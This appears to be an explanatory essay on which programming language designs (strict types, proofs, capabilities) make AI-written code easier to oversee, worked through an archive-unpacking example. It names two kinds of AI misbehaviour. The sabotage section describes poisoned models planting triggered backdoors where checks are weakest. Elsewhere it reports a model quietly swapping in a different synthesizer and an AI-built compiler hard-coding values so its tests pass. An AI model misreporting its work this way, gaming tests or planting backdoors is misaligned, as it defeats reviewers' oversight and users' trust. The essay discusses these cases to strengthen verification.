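# Programming language designs that make machine-written code easier to oversee

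## Why machine-written code is hard to check, and what a language can settle

A programming language determines what a program can express and how much anyone can establish about the program without running it. Some languages let almost any text run, and faults surface later. In others, the compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, rejects code that breaks certain rules. In a few, the author can supply a mathematical proof that the code does what it should. People designed nearly all of these languages for human authors. AI systems now write a large share of new software, and engineers and researchers disagree about which kind of language makes that software easiest to oversee, meaning to check that it does what its users want and nothing else.

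### More code than people can read

On GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, programmers propose changes through pull requests, bundles of edits that a colleague normally reads before they are added to the program. AI agents, models that work through a task on their own, wrote the first drafts of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) puts the number of agent-drafted pull requests at 110 million in September, about six times the number in March. Rojas (2026) points out in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the true share may be higher, because GitHub can count only the agents it detects.

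Nobody has a figure for how much code AI writes across the whole industry, but the available measures are all rising steeply. Google put AI's share of its new code at 75% in April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). In DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026), developers at more than 400 companies reported an average of 51.9% for the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4% a quarter earlier. DX treats these answers as estimates of how much work developers hand over to AI, since nobody counted lines. Counting only the AI use that authors declare gives a far lower number, but misses undeclared use. *a year of ai disclosure in critical packages* (2026) found such declarations on 5.32% of July 2026 commits (saved changes) to 5,682 heavily used open-source projects, up from 0.48% the previous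 August.

Code review has not kept pace with the code that agents produce. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) followed 718 firms and compared those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or never. Agents raised the lines of code written by 30% and the number of pull requests by 23%. Finished work, measured by the tasks that firms closed in their tracking systems, showed no statistically significant rise, and the data rule out one above 12%. Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review, since reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes went back for revision. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, had roughly twice as many pull requests in April 2026 as a year before but only about 40% more engineers, so pull requests per engineer rose by about 40%. In LeadDev's *Shipping faster, thinking less?*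 (2026), Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at Honeycomb, described a "massive backlog" and warned that people who review all day tire and start approving everything.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that, in the public projects it examined, the share of agents' pull requests merged without review fell from over half to about 12% by February 2026, close to the 14% for human ones. But the median agent pull request was merged faster than the median human one in every month of the study. This could be because the tasks were easier or because reviewers read the code less closely, and the time to merge doesn't show which.

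It is also unclear whether machine-written code is worse than human code. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that agents' pull requests in popular repositories had "security smells", patterns that often accompany vulnerabilities, no more often than human ones. Agents may write conservative code, or the people steering them may give them only well-bounded tasks; the study's design could not separate these explanations. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, the chief architect of the proof assistant Lean, puts the share of AI-generated code that fails basic security tests at nearly half. The two findings can both be true, since human code also has many security flaws and contributing to a maintained project differs from taking a security test. In either case, the main constraint is how much attention people can give to the code.

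### What people find when they read

Reading code is a fairly good way to find faults. LeadDev cites research by Capers Jones from 2008 in which formal inspections found 60–65% of latent defects, against about 30% for most kinds of testing. Security flaws have proved harder to find. In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to review a small web application by hand. The application had seven known vulnerabilities of three well-documented types (one of them, SQL injection, lets an attacker enter database commands through a form field). None of the developers found all seven. More experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate, and those who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones, so a project could not identify its best reviewers just by seniority or the length of their reports.

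The experiment was small and used a single application, and its reviewers knew what they were looking for, which everyday reviewers often don't. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, most of whom did not mention security at first when asked what they attend to in a review. Telling reviewers to look for security problems helps a good deal, but many still miss them. In *Less is More* (2022), 3% of uninstructed reviewers found one vulnerability and 21% found another, compared with about 46% and 62% of those told to look for security problems.

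Those reviewers were all reading ordinary code. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, the software engineering researcher Diomidis Spinellis (2026) argues that code from an AI demands more of a reviewer. A programmer who changes an unfamiliar program unaided has to understand it first, because a change made without understanding will usually fail. Spinellis calls this a built-in "control gate". Someone reviewing an AI's change that has passed the automatic tests has no such gate, because the change already appears to work. The reviewer has no objective way to tell whether he has understood it or only thinks he has.

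People judge this badly. Spinellis cites the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they can explain a sewing machine or a can opener until someone asks them to. He adds that language models produce likely-looking text, so their faults look plausible too, whereas a human's mistake often strikes another person as odd. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion and check it less, adds to the problem. Spinellis is applying general psychology to code review and has not measured reviewers on AI-written code, so the size of the effect is still unknown. The gate is missing from the procedure however large the effect is.

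### A program that unpacks an archive

Suppose a website lets people upload an archive, a single file such as a .zip that holds many others in compressed form. A program on the server unpacks it into a folder reserved for that user. An agent might deliver this:

```
for entry in archive:
    path = folder + "/" + entry.name
    write(path, decompress(entry.data))
```

The owner of the website has four requirements:

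1. The program never crashes or corrupts memory.
2. It restores exactly what the user packed.
3. It writes only inside the folder.
4. It reads and sends nothing else.

The three lines look right, but they can write files outside the folder. Whoever makes the archive chooses the names in it, and in a file name `..` means "the folder above". An entry called `../../site/login.php` goes up two levels and may replace the website's own login page. A reviewer who knows this trick will spot the problem, but to anyone else the loop will seem to do what its author promised.

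The other dangers are inside `decompress`, which the reviewer may never read. Each entry in an archive includes a number giving the length of its contents. If the code trusts that number and allocates too little memory, the contents overwrite adjacent memory. A language with memory safety prevents this by guaranteeing that a program never reads or writes memory it has no right to. An arithmetic error might change one byte in one file out of ten thousand. And in most languages any function can open any file or network connection, so the reviewer can't tell from the call `decompress(entry.data)` whether the function also sends the website's password file to a stranger.

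These requirements differ in what it takes to state them. Memory safety means the same thing for every program, so a language's designers can settle it once for all of them. Exact restoration needs a statement about this program in particular. Writing only inside the folder and sending nothing elsewhere concern what the program can access. A person could in principle judge these two without knowing how decompression works, if the language made that access easy to see.

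### Why a weaker checker can judge a stronger author

Solving a hard sudoku may take an hour, but checking that every row, column and box of a finished grid holds each digit once takes a minute and no special skill. Checking software can also be easier than writing it. The proposals for overseeing machine-written code depend on this difference, an approach LeadDev calls "trusting the checker, not the generator". The checker, which may be a person, a simple program or a less capable model, can judge the code even if it is weaker than the author.

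Code is not always easier to check than to write, and Spinellis argues that checking it by eye can demand more than writing it did. Automated checking is limited too, because no procedure can take any program and always decide correctly whether it will, say, write outside a given folder. Mathematicians proved this in the mid-twentieth century. Most designs combine two ways around this limit. The author can supply extra evidence with the code, such as declarations or a proof, so that the checker only has to follow the evidence rather than find it. The checker can also reject everything it fails to confirm, including some harmless programs that the author then has to rewrite.

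Mark Seemann, a programmer and author of books on software design, argues in *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* (2026) that a language for machine authors should have as many guardrails as possible, including ones that people would find inconvenient. He thinks AI has changed the trade-off, because an AI needs only some computing time to satisfy guardrails that are a nuisance for a human programmer.

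A language can make a property easier to check by letting a program check it across all of the code, or by making it visible in one small place where a person can check it. For example, if code could write only to folders that its caller passes in, a reviewer worried about overwritten login pages could read the single line `unpack(archive, folder)` and skip the thousand lines behind it.

### The terms of the comparison

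A *type* is the declared kind of a value, such as a number, a text or a file. A type system is the set of rules a compiler uses to reject programs that would use a value in a way its type does not allow. For example, a line that passes the number 7 to `write` where a path belongs will not compile.

A *specification* is a precise statement, in logic or code, of what a program must do. De Moura gives one for zlib, a compression library in very wide use, which an AI agent recently rewrote in Lean. In simplified form it runs:

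$$\text{size}(d) < 2^{30} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{decompress}(\text{compress}(d, \ell)) = d$$

for every piece of data $d$, measured in bytes, and every compression level $\ell$. That comes close to the requirement that the unpacker restore exactly what the user packed, though it covers only data that this same library compressed. An archive from some other program falls outside it.

A *proof* is a chain of steps, each following from earlier ones by a fixed rule, that ends in the claim that the program meets its specification. The agent also proved the zlib statement, with minimal human guidance. The proof covers every value of $d$, whereas a test would have tried only some of them, perhaps millions.

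The *checker* is whatever gives the verdict, such as the part of a compiler that compares types or the kernel of a proof assistant. A proof assistant is a program in which people or machines write proofs, and its kernel is the small part that checks every step. De Moura wants a kernel of a few thousand lines, short enough for someone to audit completely, and would not require anyone to trust the AI that found the proof.

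A checker is *sound* if every program it accepts has the property it checks for. A sound checker for memory safety never accepts an unpacker that overruns its memory, but it may reject a safe one.

The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold: the checker, the compiler, the model of the hardware, the specification and any unverified code around the verified part. For the zlib theorem, it includes Lean's kernel and compiler and the wording of the theorem. De Moura's claim that machine-checked proofs leave "no room for error" is fair for the steps of the proof but too strong for the program as a whole.

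An *escape hatch* is a language feature that switches a check off. Java and C# let a programmer cast a value to a more specific type than the compiler can confirm, and if the programmer is wrong, the error appears only when the program runs. Seemann reports writing C# without such casts for more than a decade, so at least a disciplined programmer can avoid them.

### Mistakes and sabotage

The unpacker's faults described so far were mistakes, whereas sabotage is harmful behaviour that the code's author adds on purpose. When the author is an AI, the intent may be a third party's. De Moura describes an attacker who poisons a model's training data, or takes over the service through which programmers reach it, to put subtle vulnerabilities into everything the model writes.

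Random tests are more likely to catch an accidental mistake than deliberate sabotage. If a mistake affects one archive in a thousand, 5,000 random tests will miss it with a probability of $0.999^{5000}$, or about 0.7%. But a saboteur can make the unpacker send files away only when the archive contains an entry with one particular 16-byte name. A random name matches with a probability of $2^{-128}$, so a trillion random tests would find it with a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-27}$. Unlike someone who makes a mistake, a saboteur who knows the checks puts the harm where they are weakest, such as in an escape hatch or in something the specification leaves out.

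Some failures fit neither description well. Sam Aaron, who makes software for live-coded music, asked a model to get an old sound engine called SuperCollider running in a web browser. LeadDev reports that he had a working demo half an hour later, but that the model had failed to get SuperCollider running and had quietly built a different synthesizer to make the sound. De Moura makes a similar complaint about a C compiler that AI agents wrote in two weeks, which he says contains hard-coded values that serve only to pass its tests. Neither case need involve malice, but a check designed to catch only honest mistakes would have passed both, because the sound or test result it measured was correct.

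### Six views

Seemann and other advocates of strong static types want the compiler to reject whole categories of error before a program runs. De Moura would have AI systems write in languages such as Lean, in which the author proves that the code meets a specification. Under proof-carrying code, the compiled program comes with a proof that it obeys a stated policy, and the receiver checks the proof before running the program. Capability-safe languages let code use a file or a network connection only through a capability, an unforgeable reference that names the resource and gives the right to use it. Supporters of domain-specific languages would confine the AI to a small language that is made for one kind of task and cannot express most harmful programs. Others would keep the languages that models and reviewers know well, such as Python, and put the effort into much heavier testing.

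## The case for mainstream languages with strong types

The proposal that would change the least for working programmers is to use a popular general-purpose language with a strict compiler. Matsakis (2026), in *What agents mean for Rust (and vice versa)*, argues that Rust, which he helped design, keeps agents on track because its compiler rejects whole classes of error before anyone reads the code. Balahan and Seroter (2026), in *Why Go is an Ideal Language for AI-Assisted Software Engineering*, put more weight on readability. They argue that people check code faster when all of it looks alike and nothing in it is implicit. Both work at Google, where Balahan is a product manager for Go. All three writers have a stake in the language they recommend, and Matsakis readily admits his.

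Mark Seemann has no such stake. In *Which programming language is best suited for LLM-based generation?* he says he would not trust an important system that an AI had written in C, a language that lets a program read and write memory freely, even if the AI were much better than today's. Testing may convince people that a black box works, but he thinks it is much harder to be sure that it is secure.

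### What type soundness guarantees

A language is type-sound if no program its compiler accepts can apply an operation to a value of the wrong kind. In 1978 the computer scientist Robin Milner summarized this in the slogan that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong".

The usual proof uses two facts. The notation $e : T$ means that expression $e$ has type $T$, and $e \to e'$ means that running $e$ for one step gives $e'$.

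- Progress: if $e : T$, then $e$ is a finished value or there is some $e'$ with $e \to e'$.
- Preservation: if $e : T$ and $e \to e'$, then $e' : T$.

Progress means that the language always has a rule for the next step of an unfinished, well-typed program. Preservation means that the program is still well-typed after that step, so progress applies again. The guarantee therefore covers every input and every length of run, including the ones no tester would think of.

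The usefulness of a type system's guarantee depends on what the language counts as going wrong. C doesn't define what happens when a program performs certain operations, such as reading memory it has already freed. Programmers call this undefined behaviour, and attackers exploit it. Rust's central guarantee is that a program that compiles and contains no code marked `unsafe` never has undefined behaviour. This guarantee includes memory safety.

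Even a modest type system helps catch a typical mistake of language models, calling functions that do not exist. In Python, such a call fails only when that line runs, which may be months later. Balahan and Seroter point out that Go's compiler rejects it immediately, so the agent can read the error message and fix the code before a person sees it.

### Ownership and borrowing

Most memory-safe languages, including Go, rely on a garbage collector, which frees memory while the program runs once nothing refers to it. Rust doesn't need one because its compiler enforces three rules. Every value has exactly one owner, and the value is freed when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through references, but at any moment the value can have either several read-only references or a single one that can change it. No reference may outlive the value.

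The compiler rejects this program:

```
let mut names = vec![String::from("a.txt")];
let first = &names[0];
names.push(String::from("b.txt"));
println!("{}", first);
```

The first line makes a list of file names. The second borrows the first name for reading, and that borrow lasts until the fourth line prints the name. But the third line adds a name to the list, which requires an exclusive borrow that allows changes. The two borrows overlap, so the program does not compile.

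The rule exists because a list occupies one continuous block of memory. When the block is full, `push` copies the names to a larger block and frees the old one, and `first` would then point into freed memory. The equivalent C++ program compiles, and it may well print the right text in a test. If the author swaps the last two lines, Rust accepts the program. Rust rejects the original even when the list has spare room and nothing would go wrong, because a sound check has to reject some safe programs.

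The same rules prevent data races, in which two parts of a program running at the same time change the same memory. They also apply to resources other than memory. For example, Rust closes a network connection when its owner goes out of scope, so an agent cannot forget to close it. Matsakis gives this as an example of a guardrail that goes well beyond checking the names and types of fields.

### Missing cases and unchecked values

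An archive can hold folders and links as well as files. A link points to another place on the disk. A malicious archive might contain a link called `photos` that points to the website's own folder, followed by a file called `photos/login.php`. An unpacker that follows the link will overwrite the login page, even though neither name contains `..`.

In Rust the author would probably declare the kinds of entry as a sum type, a type whose values each take exactly one of several listed forms:

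```
enum Kind { File, Folder, Link }

match entry.kind {
    Kind::File   => write_file(entry),
    Kind::Folder => make_folder(entry),
}
```

This does not compile, because the `match` has no line for `Link`. Some languages only give a warning here, and Seemann advises programmers to make the compiler treat warnings as errors. The author might add a line that follows the link, which compiles but is dangerous, or a catch-all line that covers every remaining case. Either way, a reviewer can see the decision in the code and question it. Rust handles failure similarly. A function that can fail returns a `Result`, which holds either a value or an error, and the caller must deal with the possibility of an error to get the value.

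Wrapper types make it impossible to use an unchecked value where the program needs a checked one:

```
pub struct InsidePath(PathBuf);

impl InsidePath {
    pub fn new(folder: &Path, name: &str) -> Option<InsidePath> { ... }
}

fn write(path: &InsidePath, data: &[u8]) { ... }
```

A `PathBuf` is an ordinary file path, and an `InsidePath` is a path that has passed a check. The path it wraps is private, so code elsewhere in the program can obtain an `InsidePath` only by calling `new`, which returns nothing if the name would lead out of the folder. The check runs when the archive arrives, because the names aren't known before then, but the compiler ensures that no one can skip it. If an agent writes code that passes an ordinary path to `write`, the code won't compile.

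A reviewer can then concentrate on the body of `new`, perhaps a dozen lines. Those lines need care because they must handle absolute paths as well as `..` and links. If the name is an absolute path such as `/etc/passwd`, Rust's standard function for joining a folder and a name drops the folder altogether.

### Strict Rust and plain Go

Go offers much less of this. It has no sum types, so code that omits a case still compiles, and a caller can ignore an error that a function returns. Data races are possible and can corrupt memory. Go gives an uninitialized variable a default value, such as zero or an empty text, contrary to Balahan and Seroter's claim that such code will not compile. Any part of a Go program can therefore create an empty `InsidePath` that never went through the check.

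Go's designers deliberately left features out. The language usually offers one obvious way to write something, and a standard tool formats all Go code identically. Balahan and Seroter argue that when a language offers many ways, a model will mix styles, and reviewers will tire from working out what each passage is for. Go's large standard library also gives agents less reason to bring in outside packages, which may be abandoned or malicious. These arguments are plausible, but Balahan and Seroter offer no measurements of how fast or how well people review Go.

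Rust is harder to read because readers have to follow the borrowing as well as the logic. Matsakis thinks agents make some extra "noise" in the code tolerable, as long as the main path stays clear. Still, Rust's checks apply even to lines nobody reads, whereas a uniform style helps only if someone reads the code. Because reviewers are now so short of time, this favours Rust for the errors its compiler can detect.

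### How much types catch

In 2017 Zheng Gao, Christian Bird and Earl Barr measured how many real bugs a type checker would have caught in JavaScript, which has no static types. They took 400 bugs that public projects had fixed, went back to the code just before each fix, added type declarations by hand and ran two type checkers, Flow and TypeScript. Each checker detected 15% of the bugs. These bugs had already survived testing and review, so the figure leaves out those that types would have caught while someone was still writing the code. Rust's compiler is also stricter than either checker, so it might catch more. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that most bugs are type errors.

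Google has been adding Rust to Android, its phone operating system, alongside C and C++. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports one potential memory-safety vulnerability in about 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical rate for Android's C and C++ is close to 1,000 per million lines.

The Rust rate is uncertain because it rests on a single flaw. By the usual statistical standard, one observed flaw is compatible with a true average of up to about 5.6, or 1.1 per million lines, which would still be some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++. A more serious problem is that people have had much longer to find flaws in the old code, and the Rust code may have some that nobody has found yet. Even so, the 5 million lines of Rust would have to contain about 5,000 flaws to match the old rate.

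Google also found that Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers undid medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the engineers write both languages, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But Google did not assign the tasks at random, and developers may have used Rust for newer, cleaner parts of the system. The figures cover 2023 to 2025 and do not separate out AI-written code.

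For AI authors the evidence is more direct but comes from much smaller tasks. Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), in *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, applied the type rules while the model was still writing. A model produces code one token at a time, a token being a character or a short run of them. If $L$ is the set of well-typed programs and $s \circ s'$ means $s$ followed by $s'$, then the beginnings that can still lead to a well-typed program are

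$$L^p = \{\, s \mid \exists s' : s \circ s' \in L \,\}.$$

Whenever the model picks a token that would take the text outside $L^p$, the system sets that token's probability to zero and the model picks again. An ordinary compiler cannot do this because it checks only finished programs. In one example, a model had written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number but `parseInt` takes text. Without the constraint, the model completed the call and the program did not compile. The constrained system searched for operations that turn a number into text, and the model then correctly chose `.toString()`.

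Type errors accounted for 94% of the compile errors in the models' TypeScript. The method cut compile errors by more than half, but the number of programs that did their task correctly rose by only 3.5–5.5%. It helped most in repairing code that did not compile, where correct repairs rose by 37% on average. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) points out that the two benchmarks consist of standalone functions and that the implementation does not support imports or programmer-defined types. So the method as built could not enforce a wrapper like `InsidePath`.

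In *TypePilot*, Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic (2025) tested whether models write safer code when told to use types well. They gave three open models nine small tasks in Scala, which has a rich type system. The tasks included averaging a list of ages and searching for a file. In the baseline, the model just wrote the code. A second prompt asked it to use types for safety. In the TypePilot method, one copy of the model wrote the code, another listed its vulnerabilities, and a third rewrote the code so that Scala's types would deal with them.

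The researchers graded the results by hand:

| | Baseline | Safety prompt | TypePilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks on ordinary and unusual inputs passed (of 45) | 19 | 23 | 35 |
| Programs fully robust to injected commands or links (of 15) | 1 | 6 | 14 |

These are large gains, but TypePilot also gave the model a second attempt and a list of its own mistakes. No version gave the model the list without the types, so the experiment cannot show how much the types contributed. However, TypePilot beat another two-stage method, in which the model planned for safety before writing code, so extra steps alone probably do not explain all of the gains. The models tested are also far behind today's.

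One of the published programs wraps file names in a type called `Filename` and checks that they contain only letters, digits, dots, hyphens and underscores. The check blocks `../../site/login.php`, because of the slashes, but accepts the bare name `..`. More seriously, the type's constructor is public, so other code can create a `Filename` from any text without running the check. Sternfeld and colleagues describe the design as eliminating a whole class of vulnerabilities, but it would do so only if the constructor were private and the check correct. A reviewer of such code should look for both, and can do so here by reading about ten lines.

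### Unsafe blocks as a place to look

Some programs have to do things that Rust's compiler cannot check, such as accessing hardware or calling code written in C. The code's author puts these operations in a block marked `unsafe`. The compiler still applies most of its usual checks inside the block, but the author must guarantee that the operations it cannot check are valid. Kobzol (2026), in *How memory safety CVEs differ between Rust and C/C++*, explains that memory errors in Rust nearly always need such a block. A reviewer looking for memory errors can therefore search for the word `unsafe`. Vander Stoep estimates that about 4% of Android's Rust code is inside these blocks.

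The near-miss in Android came from there. It was an overflow in an image decoder, which, like `decompress`, has to unpack untrusted data. Google fixed it before release, and Android's memory allocator would have made the overflow cause a crash rather than let an attacker in.

Nearly every Rust program also depends on unsafe code that its author never sees, because the standard library uses it inside functions that are safe to call, such as `push` in the example above. In November 2024 the Rust Foundation and Amazon's cloud division began offering rewards for proofs that the library, which has roughly 34,000 functions, contains no undefined behaviour. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* gives the results up to September 2026. Contributors first wrote 725 harnesses by hand. A harness is a small program that calls one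 function so that a tool called Kani can check it for all inputs. Contributors also wrote more than 50 proofs with another tool. By October 2025 this work had levelled off, with only a small fraction of the library covered.

Amazon's engineers then built a tool that generates the harnesses automatically. It produced 16,748, and Kani verified that 11,970 of them were free of the kinds of undefined behaviour it supports, such as reading outside a block of memory. That is impressive coverage for a library that changes every six weeks, but only 4,645 of the harnesses were for unsafe functions and 1,126 for safe functions that wrap unsafe code. The other two thirds were for functions where the compiler's checks already prevent most of this behaviour.

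Rust code can still contain memory errors. Bae (2026), in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library*, describes several that Microsoft researchers found with an AI system, some of which a program could trigger without any unsafe code of its own. In one recurring pattern, the library's unsafe code relied on other code not to panic, which is Rust's term for stopping on an error. Errors can also arise where Rust calls code in other languages. *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries* ran libraries that call foreign code and found 46 cases of undefined or undesired behaviour in 37 of them. This matters for the unpacker, because many programs leave decompression to an old C library.

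The compiler has faults too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes four ways of using language models to find errors that automated tests rarely detect. The researchers asked Claude to prove that safe Rust is safe. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude produced dozens of counterexamples, including a five-line program without unsafe code that reads freed memory. *What the 11-year-old Rust borrow checker bug means* (Owen, 2026) describes another such bug, reported in October. Rust's maintainers say that exploiting it takes deliberately malicious code. Bugs like these hardly affect the odds of an honest mistake, but an author intent on sabotage could look for them.

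### What the reviewer still has to judge

If an agent rewrites the archive program in Rust without unsafe blocks or calls to C, the program can no longer corrupt memory, apart from faults in the compiler and the standard library. It can still crash, because a Rust program panics if it reads past the end of a list, for instance, and a panic usually ends the program. So the compiler enforces the dangerous part of the owner's first requirement, and the rest still needs testing.

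`InsidePath` helps keep the program inside the folder. But any Rust code can call the standard library's function for writing files, which accepts any path, so the reviewer has to search for such calls or the project has to ban them automatically. The types also don't stop `decompress` from sending data elsewhere, since a function that opens a network connection can have the same type as one that doesn't. Capability-safe languages deal with that problem directly.

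The types also don't ensure that the program restores what the user packed. `decompress` takes bytes and returns either bytes or an error, but a function that always returned an empty file could have the same type. This is the main objection to relying on types. John Rooney built a web scraper of about 700 lines in Rust, with an AI writing most of the code. He reports in *The compiler caught a lot. It didn't catch enough* that the code compiled cleanly and was still wrong. Kobzol gives the example of a programmer who forgets to restrict the administrators' page to administrators, which can happen in any language.

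Advocates of strict types accept that a compiler cannot check whether code does what its users need. Seemann says the joke that Haskell code probably works if it compiles is untrue, because no compiler can tell that the programmer misunderstood the customer. Matsakis describes agents whose code passed his first few tests but failed the next in a way he could not have imagined, because they had missed the logic he wanted. He writes that types can show "the absence of bugs, but not the presence of correctness". Advocates reply that a reviewer who does not have to look for uses of freed memory, invented functions and forgotten cases can spend that time on logic.

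Google's figures fit that reply, since Rust changes took less time to review and developers undid fewer of them. It is less certain that reviewers will use the saved time this way when an AI wrote the code. Matsakis quotes Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who called Rust perfect for agents because code that compiles is more or less correct. A reviewer who believes that may read less. The saving is also uneven for the unpacker. The reviewer can check the paths by reading a dozen lines and running a search, but has to read all of `decompress` to judge whether it restores files intact. The types in everyday Rust cannot express that requirement, though tools such as Verus let an author state it and add a proof that the code meets it.

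## The case for languages in which programs are proved correct

In some languages an author can state exactly what a program must do, for instance that `decompress` returns the data the user compressed, and prove that the code does it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that such proofs should replace reading AI-written code. The AI would write both the program and the proof, a small checker would accept or reject the proof, and people would read only the specification. Nobody would need to read the code, just as few programmers now read the machine code a compiler produces.

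Researchers have written such proofs for decades, but they have been rare because they take so much work. By 2009 the team behind seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C, had spent 20 person-years on 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 for each line of code. Kleppmann points out that for most software, bugs cost less than such a proof would. He expects language models to change the economics, because their mistakes do little harm here. If a model writes a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model tries again.

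Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, adds that once a statement is right, its proof only has to exist. The proof can be long and ugly, since nobody has to read it. He allows two exceptions. Some proofs take so much memory to check that the checker fails, and someone has to repair proofs whenever the code changes. Langley tried the approach by building a Zstandard decompressor in Lean, and in his limited tests the models avoided proofs that overwhelm the checker.

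### From plain types to dependent types

An archive stores the contents of its files one after another, with a number giving the length of each. Suppose the unpacker has a function `take` that cuts the first `n` bytes from the remaining data. With plain types, its author can declare only this:

```
take(data: Bytes, n: Int) -> Bytes
```

The compiler will reject a call that passes a file name as `n`, but it will accept −5, or a million when only ten bytes remain.

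A refinement type narrows an ordinary type by a condition:

```
take(data: Bytes, n: {v: Int | 0 <= v <= size(data)})
    -> {r: Bytes | size(r) = n}
```

Here `{v: Int | ...}` stands for the integers `v` that satisfy the condition. A program that passes on a length from the archive without checking it no longer compiles. Alcides Fonseca, who designs a language of this kind, favours liquid types, a form of refinement type that allows only conditions an SMT solver can check automatically. *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, by Fonseca, explains that the program's author then writes no proofs. But the type of `take` still allows it to return `n` zeros.

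Preconditions and postconditions can rule that out. In the notation of Verus, a tool for verifying Rust:

```
fn take(data: &Vec<u8>, n: usize) -> (r: Vec<u8>)
  requires n <= data.len()
  ensures  r.len() == n,
           forall |i: int| 0 <= i < n ==> r[i] == data[i]
```

The caller must satisfy the `requires` condition, and the function must then satisfy the `ensures` conditions. The last line means that every byte of the result equals the byte at the same position in the data. This is a full specification of `take`, and no function that returns wrong bytes can meet it.

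In Lean, which has dependent types, all of this can go into the type:

```
def take (data : Vector UInt8 m) (n : Nat) (h : n ≤ m) :
  { r : Vector UInt8 n // ∀ (i : Nat) (hi : i < n), r[i] = data[i] }
```

`Vector UInt8 m` is the type of lists of exactly `m` bytes. The argument `h` is a proof that `n` is at most `m`, and a caller without this proof cannot call the function. The result is a list of `n` bytes together with a proof that each byte is correct.

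These four versions overlap. Fonseca notes that programmers can prove as much in LiquidHaskell, a refinement-type system, as in Lean if they write proofs in it. They can also use Lean with only its automatic prover, which takes about as much effort as using liquid types.

### How a proof can be a program

The argument `h` illustrates the principle on which Lean and Rocq rest. A statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is a value of that type. A proof that A implies B is therefore a function that turns any evidence for A into evidence for B. For example:

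```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun h => ⟨h.right, h.left⟩
```

The statement after the colon in the first line is that if A and B hold, then B and A hold. The second line is the proof, a function that receives evidence `h` for "A and B" and returns its two pieces in the opposite order.

To check the proof, the kernel works out the type of this function and compares it with the statement. If the author had written `⟨h.left, h.right⟩`, the function would return evidence for "A and B", and the kernel would reject it because the types would not match. The proof of a theorem about all numbers is also a function, which takes any number and returns a proof for that number. Such a function may call itself on a smaller number, which amounts to proof by induction. Lean accepts only recursion that ends, because a function that never returns could "prove" anything.

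Real proofs in this form are far too long to write by hand, so authors write *tactics*, commands that build pieces of the proof. A faulty tactic can waste time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks the finished proof regardless of how it was produced. The same applies when a language model writes the proof. The author can still cheat by marking a step as unproved or declaring a convenient assumption as an axiom, but one command lists every axiom a theorem depends on.

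### Solvers and kernels

Dafny, Verus and F* spare the author most of this work by using an SMT solver. The verifier turns the code and its specification into logical formulas and asks the solver to look for a counterexample. Take this call:

```
if n <= data.len() { entry = take(&data, n); }
```

The verifier has to establish the precondition of `take`, so it asks whether any values satisfy

$$n \le \text{size} \;\wedge\; \neg\,(n \le \text{size}).$$

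The solver finds no counterexample, so the verifier accepts the call. Without the `if`, it would find one, such as $n = 1$ and $\text{size} = 0$. In easy cases, the programmer adds only the specification to the code. According to Microsoft's *Practical, High-Performance Verification in Rust*, Verus lets programmers write specifications and proofs in Rust itself. Verus also builds on Rust's borrowing rules, which already guarantee that no other code changes a value at the same time.

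Statements about all values of some kind are difficult for a solver. It cannot try every value, so it picks promising ones by rules of thumb, and it may find neither a proof nor a counterexample. Langley has seen F* run a solver for hours with no sign of whether it would finish. Regular users learn to guess what the solver can handle and write everything to suit it.

De Moura makes two further objections in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*. The first is that proofs that depend on a solver's rules of thumb often break when the solver changes, or when a developer rewords a specification without changing its meaning. The second is that a bare pass or fail gives a model no information it can use to fix a failed proof, whereas after each step Lean shows what remains to be proved and which facts are available. He has an obvious interest in Lean, but he also created Z3, the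 solver that Dafny, Verus and F* normally use.

*Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (Fang and Xiong, 2026) reports an experiment that supports the point about feedback. An agent had 30 minutes to write and verify a simulator for a simple processor. It finished in Rocq, but in Dafny it wrote 2,070 lines and could not complete the verification, because the solver kept timing out without indicating why and the agent tried one variation after another. Fang and Xiong ran each version once, with one model, and had to adapt their method to Dafny, so the result is suggestive at best.

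There is also good evidence in favor of these languages. Amazon's engineers used Dafny to rebuild the program that decides who may access what in its cloud. *Formally Verified Cloud Scale Authorization* reports that the new version went into production in early 2024 and makes decisions three times faster than the old one. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming* reports that agents wrote an entire verified garbage collector for OCaml, with more than 100,000 lines of F* and its sublanguage Pulse, so solver trouble evidently does not stop agents from finishing large projects.

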